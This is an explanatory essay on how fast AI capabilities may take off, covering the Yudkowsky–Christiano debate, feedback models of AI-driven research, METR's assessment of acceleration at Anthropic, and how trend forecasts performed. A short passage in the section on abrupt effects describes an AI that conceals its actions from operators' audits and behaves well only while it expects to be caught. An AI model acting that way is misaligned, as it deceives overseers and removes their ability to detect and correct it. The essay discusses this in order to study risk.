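In Yudkowsky and Bensinger's analogy, the human brain corresponds to the Sun. Kelvin's calculation, combined with the geologists' dates, ruled out the known energy sources, but nobody has shown that today's AI methods can't match the brain if researchers keep scaling and improving them. Evidence since 2021 mostly favours Shah on this point. AI models descended from GPT-3 have gone from doing tasks that take people a few minutes at most to doing tasks that take twelve hours or more, without a wholly new basic design.

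This doesn't rule out a better design that would improve AI abruptly. But a forecaster who puts the chance of such a design well above the base rate needs to explain what it would do that current methods can't, and why the gain would come all at once.

### Smooth abilities with abrupt effects

Even if every ability improves smoothly, its effects may change abruptly. Yudkowsky's most worrying example is an AI that can hide what it does. Suppose its operators check 100 of its actions, and it has the same independent chance of concealing each one. If that chance is 95%, the probability that they notice nothing is 0.6%. At 99% it is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%, even though the AI's score on a test of concealment has risen by less than five percentage points overall.

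The AI's behaviour may also change along the way. An AI that expects to be caught misbehaving has a reason to behave well, but loses that reason once it is confident that nobody will notice. Its operators could see good behaviour until shortly before it became dangerous.

A steady fall in price can cause abrupt adoption. If AI costs eight times as much as a person for some job, and the cost halves every year, no employer saves money by switching in the first three years. After that, nearly all of them do. Across a whole economy this tends to average out, because different jobs reach that point at different times, but much less so if many jobs require the same ability that AI still lacks.

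Laws and slow institutions can also delay the effects of AI's abilities. Yudkowsky expected them to keep AI out of much of the economy, so economic output might stay on trend until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission. Christiano's economic test would then fail even if scores on every benchmark had risen smoothly.

For people preparing for dangerous AI, the time between a clear warning and the danger matters more than the shape of a benchmark curve. If the warning comes when AI has reached a tenth of the dangerous level of some ability, that ability has to double 3.3 more times to become dangerous.

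| Path after the warning | Time left |
|---|---|
| Smooth, doubling every seven months | 23 months |
| Same pace, but with an immediate jump of three doublings | 2 months |
| Smooth, doubling every two weeks | Under 7 weeks |

The last path has no jump but leaves the least time.

Jumps in AI capability affect what people can learn before dangerous AIs arrive. If weaker AIs misbehave first in similar ways, researchers can test safeguards on them and governments can respond to early incidents. If the dangerous behaviour appears only above a capability threshold, safeguards have to work the first time it occurs.

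### What each side expected to see first

| | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World economy | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Growth may stay near normal until the end |
| Passing human level | Slow on many tasks | Possibly sudden, once AI becomes general enough |
| AI coding tools (Codex, in 2021) | Modest value at first, then steady growth | Five years of stagnation or a huge leap in two would both be unsurprising |
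| Where the decisive AI comes from | The middle of an industry with trillions invested | Perhaps an odd prototype away from the main investment |
| Before an AI that takes off in a day | An AI that could have done so in a month, years earlier | Perhaps no comparable predecessor |

Christiano's column rules out much more than Yudkowsky's. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit whenever AI surprised people, without saying beforehand what would happen. Lyell made much the same complaint about the catastrophists.

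Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about Christiano. He argued that after any leap, someone could find a measure on which progress looked smooth, and he expected this to be possible even after the world ended. But he named some evidence that would count in Christiano's favour, such as AI clearly causing world output to grow by 10% in a year. The two had trouble finding anything to bet on, but eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

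### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superintelligent AI. An article on its companion site accepts extending a steady line by a year or two. This is a more favorable view of trends than Yudkowsky's in 2021, when he asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress would even be. He also said that year that he expected everyone to die even if AI progressed gradually, so he could accept smoother trends without becoming more optimistic.

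MIRI has conceded less about how quickly AI passes human level. According to a summary of its case that circulated in 2025, AI often vastly outstrips people as soon as it can do a task at all. One sympathetic critic thought this point was important but exaggerated. In software, at least, AI took years to progress from tasks lasting minutes to tasks lasting hours, which is closer to what Christiano expected.

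People who expect continuous progress have mostly changed their minds about its speed. Cotra, who also took part in the 2021 conversations, concluded within weeks that her January 2026 forecast was too low, while the AI Futures group had just delayed its predicted date for fully automated coding by about three years. Some apparent changes of view only reflect different definitions. People who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year or two often define it less strictly, so they report a longer takeoff from AGI to superintelligence than they would under a stricter definition.

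The DeepMind researchers who assume continuity also accept that automated research could cause a large jump in AI capabilities in a short time. Christiano similarly thought in 2021 that an abrupt takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and one day that changed.

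## What happens when AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use new models in their own research as soon as the models are useful, rather than holding back in the way Christiano described, so AI's contribution has grown in stages rather than all at once. But this creates a feedback loop, in which better AI does more research that produces better AI. If the loop is strong enough, progress can rise far above a straight-line trend without a sudden jump.

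### A simple model of the feedback

Suppose a company's stock of chips never changes. Its *software level*, $A$, is the amount of AI work those chips can do, so when $A$ doubles, the same chips do twice as much. $R$ is all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. In the simplest model,

$$A = R^r$$

The exponent $r$ measures the return on research. If $r$ is 1, doubling the cumulative effort doubles the software level. If $r$ is 0.5, doubling the software level takes four times the cumulative effort.

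While people do all the research, research effort $R$ grows with hiring and doesn't depend on $A$. If $R$ doubles every year, $A$ doubles every $12/r$ months, so its growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart for any value of $r$. A steady trend from that period is therefore no evidence about how strong the feedback will be.

Once AI does all the research, effort per month is proportional to $A$, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. To double $A$, the company has to multiply $R$ by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before. But the research also goes twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling. Each doubling therefore takes

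$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before.

With $r = 1.5$, this factor is about 0.79. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next ones take 4.8, 3.8 and 3.0 months, and the infinite series takes $6/(1-0.794)$, or about 29 months. This is the hyperbolic curve from the opening example on a different timescale. With $r = 0.7$, the factor is about 1.35, so the doublings take 6, 8.1, 10.9 and 14.6 months. Progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research and keeps getting better at it.

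| Months since AI took over the research | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 1$ (straight line) | $r = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.4 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 18 | 5.3 | 8 | 18 |
| 24 | 7.6 | 16 | 188 |

After a year, the fastest series is only 0.3 doublings above the straight line, which a forecaster could easily mistake for ordinary scatter. After two years it is 3.6 doublings above, more than the invented jump of three doublings, although no month contains a jump. Allowing for occasional jumps wouldn't have helped her much, because the gap keeps widening. She wrongly assumed that the conditions behind the old trend would last.

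### How large is $r$?

Researchers estimate $r$ by comparing how much a type of software has improved with how much effort went into it. If cumulative effort grew tenfold and the software became seven times as efficient, $r$ is $\log 7/\log 10$, or about 0.85.

In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated that $r$ was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on an estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision and argued that $r$ for AI software could well be above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden later used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If $r$ is 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and if $r$ is 3.6, it takes 0.6 times as long.

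All of these estimates depend on rough measures of research effort. In the example, if early programmers did so much unrecorded work that cumulative effort grew only fivefold, $r$ rises to 1.2 and the forecast switches from slowing down to speeding up. Researchers also got more computing power as their numbers grew, so an estimate of $r$ may count gains from chips as gains from researchers. And $r$ could fall as the easy ideas run out, which would make the past value too optimistic. Newer modelling hasn't settled the matter, since Tadepalli's simulations produced self-sustaining acceleration in about half of cases.

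### Chips, training runs and judgement

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 note (Kwa (2026)), uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It makes the speed of research proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is labour and $C$ is computing power. If better software multiplies the labour but the computing power for experiments stays fixed, effort per month grows only as $A^{0.55}$. Each doubling then takes $2^{1/r - 0.55}$ times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if $r$ is above about 1.8. With $r = 1.5$, each doubling now takes 8% longer than the last instead of 21% less time.

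But companies keep buying chips. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.6 times faster each year without any extra labour. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments, but this helps less if researchers can only judge an idea by testing it on models as large as the newest ones, which keep growing.

Training runs also take time, however quickly AI designs the next model. In the series with $r = 1.5$, the fifth doubling takes 2.4 months. If a new model takes three months to train, the company can't keep to that schedule unless some of the improvements work on existing models.

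The last limit is work that AI does badly. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would speed up at most tenfold. The slow part might be choosing which questions are worth pursuing, which researchers call *taste*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is unsure whether today's training methods could give AI good taste. But Anthropic argues that breakthroughs like the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work that its Claude models now do well. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal before it has good taste, though the work left to people would eventually limit the speedup.

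### What Anthropic measured about itself

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as they had in 2021–2025. Anthropic added that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Other measures also rose quickly. In one recurring test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

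In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development, up from almost none in February. Waldvogel (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work* that "lead" meant people only supervised and gave high-level direction, and that Claude never worked fully autonomously. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

None of these numbers directly measures how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Kwa tried to estimate that from the amount of code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code makes them $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8, times as productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, research then goes about 1.8 times as fast ($2.8^{0.55}$). But AI may write longer code to do the same job. Kwa's very rough central estimate is that the code is 1.83 times as long, which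 would make researchers only about twice as productive and research about 1.5 times as fast. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

The increase in code is some evidence against a strict bottleneck. Kwa calculates that researchers could at most have doubled their code output if code were useless without a matching amount of other work and AI couldn't speed that work up. An eightfold rise suggests that extra code is still worth something, unless people write much of it because it's now easy and fun.

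Anthropic also asked its staff how much AI helped them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that in February 2026 the median researcher felt twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6, and that the average for Mythos Preview was four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the fourfold claim to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no help from AI but could do four hours of work, without tiring, in every hour. Greenblatt doubted that AI was helping that much. According to Todd, he estimated that it made staff about 1.6 times as productive, enough to make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

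There are good reasons to distrust the staff's answers. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

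### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then had a chance to look for better evidence. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that they neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

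METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse requests and redact non-public information. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

The assessment compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, so any speed-up is in addition to most of the industry-wide acceleration that began in 2024. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees got access to them, which makes progress between public releases visible. Its benchmark estimates come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

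| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Judgement of most of the METR team, on all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers error in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption in METR's scale about how difficulty varies across tasks, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Much of the estimated acceleration therefore depends on this assumption.

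METR offered two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, which could make the comparison misleading.

The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. METR's main conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", so progress on open-ended research could be slower.

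Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's overall judgement, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still describe where redactions mattered, and it acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders therefore have METR's informed opinion that the pace has doubled, and public numbers compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

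METR's access showed how much can depend on the wording of a threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

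The result surprised people who already had feedback in their models, so a forecaster can include the right process and still make it too weak. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

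METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. The staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

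Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to also give them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computation used to train the final model. If Anthropic increased labour and experimental computing power by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale under Greenblatt's formula, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

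This is a good objection to treating the whole speed-up as AI labour, but an incentive to buy chips doesn't show how many Anthropic bought for experiments. Even if Tadepalli is right, some of those chips may have been worth buying only because AI had produced more ideas to test. Whether AI should get credit for what those chips contributed depends on the question being asked, but for a forecast it matters more whether Anthropic can keep adding chips.

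Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace to how much faster researchers must be:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training computation. If each used to contribute half, and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses two to three times.
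2. Better software needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't grow faster, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required increase is perhaps ten times.

Greenblatt's formula requires only about 3.5 times as much labour to double the pace, compared with ten times in Cotra's model. The difference comes from assumptions that nobody has tested well, so Cotra's figure is a model output, not a measurement. Cotra points out that it fits the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October, but those reports came from informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

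A simple extrapolation in Cotra's article leads to superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Not finding an obvious bottleneck is weaker than having evidence that none exists, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

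### A jump, a slope change or an upward curve?

In spring 2026, the speed-up looked like it might be a single jump. Todd estimated that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in two months, a discontinuity of four months. He thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. A company that makes one exceptionally large model gets future gains early, but it can't increase its spending that fast every time.

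Later models make this explanation less likely. A year at 1.9 times the earlier pace adds nearly eleven months of progress, and Mythos Preview's four months are little more than a third of that. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a step at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but the internal models rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. METR also thought the newer models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump, though Anthropic's slow progress before late 2025 may have exaggerated the contrast.

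A slope change is therefore the best description of the year to October 2026, perhaps with a small jump inside it. But the pace could also have been rising throughout the year. These three invented histories all reach two years' worth of earlier progress by October 2026:

| Years of progress at the old pace, since October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
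| Jump worth one year in early 2026, then the old pace | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Twice the old pace throughout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Pace that rises by 11% every month | 0.7 | 2 | 4.4 | 9 |

The AI that speeds up research in 2027 should be more capable than the AI that did so in 2026. This feedback gives a forecaster a reason to take the bottom row seriously, but not enough reason to choose it, because the need to run experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could hold the pace steady.

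Scores for the next few internal models would help most in distinguishing a slope change from an upward curve, especially if testers dated each model from when researchers could first use it and ran the same new tests on older models. By April 2027, the two projections in the table differ by 1.4 years of progress at the old rate, which would be hard to dismiss as noise. Results from other developers would help show whether Anthropic had only been catching up.

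Forecasters would also need records of how much computing power went into experiments and how researchers divided their time. If the pace kept rising while Anthropic added few chips for experiments, AI labour would be the more likely cause. If the pace levelled off until more chips arrived, computing power would be limiting the feedback.

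## How smooth-trend forecasts of AI have fared

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which kind of curve would have predicted recent AI progress best. It fitted eight curves to the early scores on four measures of capability and used each curve to predict the later scores. Then it moved the cut-off forward by one score, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until it reached the end of the data. Fitting the earlier scores more closely therefore did not in itself improve a curve's result.

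The slowest-growing of the eight curves was a single straight line. Another used two straight lines, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and one for all other models. A third could change slope once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved upwards throughout, ranging from a line with a slight upturn to a hyperbola.

The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

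On the first three measures, the two separate lines predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other, so these models brought both a jump and a change in slope. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not been training models for. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change would be easy to miss.

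No forecaster could have used the winning method in time, because it requires fitting a line to reasoning models, and the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out only in September 2024. Epoch AI's test therefore shows which shape would have worked for someone who already knew where to split the data.

Epoch AI's published scores can be used to roughly estimate the size of the jump. The best model scored 132.3 in May 2024, o1-preview scored 135.2 that September, and the full o1 scored 142.3 in December. At the earlier pace of about eight points a year, the ten-point gain from May to December would have taken 15 months instead of about seven. The discontinuity was therefore equal to about eight months of progress at that pace, although the individual scores are rough (o1-preview's interval runs from about 130 to 140).

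### Why other accelerating curves did nearly as well

Several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not pin down how fast progress was growing. An invented example shows why. Suppose a score rises by 8 points a year for 18 months, leaps by 3 points, and then rises by 18 points a year for another 18 months. With one model per quarter and no noise, the best-fitting quadratic (a curve whose slope rises at a constant rate) comes out like this:

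| | True score | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Last model before the leap | 11.0 | 13.1 |
| First model after the leap | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Last model in the data | 39.8 | 40.8 |
| Six months later | 48.8 | 53.2 |
| One year later | 57.8 | 67.1 |
| Two years later | 75.8 | 99.7 |

The quadratic contains no jump, yet it is within about two points of every score in the data, which is less than the uncertainty in real ECI scores. The two curves still differ by only four or five points six months past the end of the data, where Epoch AI judged its own curves. Two years out they differ by 24 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

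The example also helps with a puzzle about dates. When Epoch AI used two lines that had to meet, it put the change in the ECI trend in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. But two lines that meet can't include a jump, so they have to start climbing early to reach the higher level. If the jump has height $J$ and the slope goes from $a$ to $b$, the lines cross

$$\frac{J}{b-a}$$

before the jump. In the example that is 3/10 of a year, or 3.6 months. Epoch AI gives the real slopes as about 8 and 15 points a year, so a jump of three points in September would be enough to move the apparent break to April. It may not be the whole explanation, because some models without reasoning were already improving faster by then.

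### From seven months to 3.6

METR has revised its estimate of the doubling time several times. The last column below shows the horizon each estimate implies for the end of 2026, starting from the five-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Implied horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 18 hours |
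| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 64 hours |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 114 hours |
| November 2026 | Recent models | 3.6 months | 64 hours |

Most of the change came from leaving out the slow years before 2024. METR had seen signs of a faster pace in its first report, but they were based on only six models, so it used seven months as its headline figure.

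The second change came from revising the test tasks, not from improvements in AI. In January, METR (2026) added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. That alone nearly doubles the forecast for the end of 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which matches the estimate from the old tasks.

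In March, METR (2026) also described a mistake in its curve-fitting. Correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which delays a forecast by five weeks at 3.6 months per doubling. The choice of which years to include affects the forecast much more.

### Forecasts by people

Early in 2025, Greenblatt thought AI progress that year might be very fast, with time horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. OpenAI and its competitors had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but Greenblatt concluded that neither had produced a very large jump. He thought there might have been a one-time bump in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, and that progress afterwards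 was close to its historical pace.

Greenblatt then lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and forecast that time horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, that rate implies a time horizon of 4.8 hours by early February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or a little over seven without the public tasks. Greenblatt had been right that there was no large jump, but his forecast was too slow on either figure.

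At first, AI progressed more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, and a commenter noted that one version of the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. Another commenter noted that the scenario had AI solving 85% of SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the end of August, when the best actual score was about 75%.

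By November 2026 the same group thought its forecasts had been too slow. Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, had until then given even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, after METR found AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, they all expected such AI in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Greenblatt had written in 2025 that automation before 2028 would mostly require a large breakthrough that broke the trend, but the group changed its forecast because of faster feedback.

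In January 2026, Cotra's middle estimate was 24 hours by the end of the year, which amounts to a doubling every 5.8 months after Opus 4.5. Her 80th percentile of 40 hours amounts to a doubling every 4.4 months. She had allowed for a somewhat faster pace than the long-run trend, but METR's 3.6 months is faster than even her 80th percentile.

In March, Cotra raised her guess for December to over 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour measurement of Opus 4.6 literally, but she was impressed that it had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December means doubling every three and a half months, very close to the rate METR published in November, so she mostly revised her estimate of the growth rate.

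She also explained why the time horizon might stop making sense. A one-hour task is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of shorter pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks and divide up the work themselves, they might keep making progress on projects of any length. The measured horizon could then shoot up after an ordinary improvement in ability. Cotra thinks dividing up the work this way probably won't fully succeed, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months.

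### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and three people estimated its time horizon before METR had measured it. On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026) predicted 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, based on the relation between general test scores and time horizons in 14 reasoning models. Todd used Anthropic's version of the ECI and got about 40 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the same rise in ECI into almost three doublings of the time horizon and got 87 hours.

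METR's interval for an early version of the model was 8.5 to 55 hours. That range excludes 87 hours but is consistent with both 16 and 40. Most of it is above 16 hours, where METR's tasks were no longer reliable.

Whether this was a jump depends on which trend it is compared with. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 at the long-run doubling time of 196 days gives eight hours by April, just below the interval, while the faster 109-day doubling time gives almost 12 hours, well inside it. Against the faster trend, Mythos Preview could have been anywhere from seven weeks behind to eight months ahead.

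Anthropic's own index showed a clearer rise, from roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 to 161. The company fitted two lines to its scores, trying different dates for the break between them. The pace of improvement rose by a factor of 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5 and by a factor of 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6. The second figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, because very few models came after that break.

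Nine days later, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, whose score fell on the old trend. This suggests that much of the rise came with Mythos Preview's larger size. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said AI had not helped significantly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

Later data make it less likely that Mythos was only an outlier. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's November chart of Anthropic's models without the mid-sized Sonnet models. A jump at Mythos fitted the data well if the slope afterwards was also 1.63 times as steep as before. The result depends on one person's choice of which models to include, but Epoch AI found the same pattern for reasoning models. There was probably both a jump of a few months and a faster trend.

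### Contests and the Olympiad bet

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%.

Minerva's result on the MATH benchmark is the clearest missed jump in the record. The forecasters expected this much progress to take nearly four years, but it took about one, a discontinuity of around three years. Google had trained Minerva on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics, had it write out its reasoning, and took its most common answer from many attempts. The forecasters had very little past data to use because MATH was only a few months old when they started.

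The forecasters did better on the other tests. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Their forecasts for a test of recognising altered images and another of classifying short videos were within four points, one too high and one too low.

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether, by the end of 2025, an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold, though neither solved the hardest problem.

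Yudkowsky won, but the result is weak evidence about jumps. He had given the outcome a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so someone who had thought the two equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. The year before he won, Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28, one point short of gold. The bet tested how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and anyone who expected fast, smooth progress would also have won it.

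Other forecasters also thought gold unlikely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records on other questions, gave gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and experts gave it 8.6%. When the institute scored the forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

### From near zero to near full marks

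Some tests have gone from almost impossible to almost solved within about a year. The leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

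The start and end scores alone don't establish that there was a jump, because steady improvement raises a percentage score fastest in the middle of the scale. Perfectly steady improvement over those fourteen months would have taken the FrontierMath score from 5% to 48% after six months and 94% after twelve.

But the pace on FrontierMath seems faster than general progress. On the steeper of the two example benchmarks that Epoch AI used to explain the ECI, a rise from 5% to 97.6% takes about 31 ECI points, or two years at 15 points a year. FrontierMath may be a steeper test than that one. Mathematics may also have improved faster than other abilities, which would fit Epoch AI's finding that progress is faster where a computer can check the answer.

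There is also a selection effect. People who design a new test choose problems that current models fail, because a test that models already pass is useless. Scores therefore start near zero, and people talk about the tests on which scores then rose quickly.

### Do the trends overstate real work?

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have been too optimistic about what the trends mean. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon implied by a model's ECI score was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data gave about 12 minutes and Google's about 9 minutes.

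A gap that size need not change the slope of the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, if the gap stayed constant, AI would reach each level on real work about 18 months after reaching it on METR's tasks. Anyone who reads dates for automated research straight off the chart would have to move them back considerably.

Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon and the extrapolations aren't parallel. The internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. This is the stronger part of his case, because a lower slope would make the forecasts worse every year. But it rests on four months of data from one company, and METR's trend predicts only a little more than one doubling in that time.

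Part of the gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of real tasks are so unclear or badly set up that nobody could do them. To succeed at 80% overall, an AI must then succeed at 94% of the rest, which raises the odds it needs from 4:1 to 16:1. On METR's curve for GPT-5, the horizon is 25 minutes at 80% success and under five minutes at 94%. That accounts for a factor of more than five in the 33-fold gap, which would leave a factor of about six unexplained.

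METR's human times also come from people new to the task, who usually need longer than an employee who knows the code. A task that METR lists at several hours can therefore take such an employee much less time.

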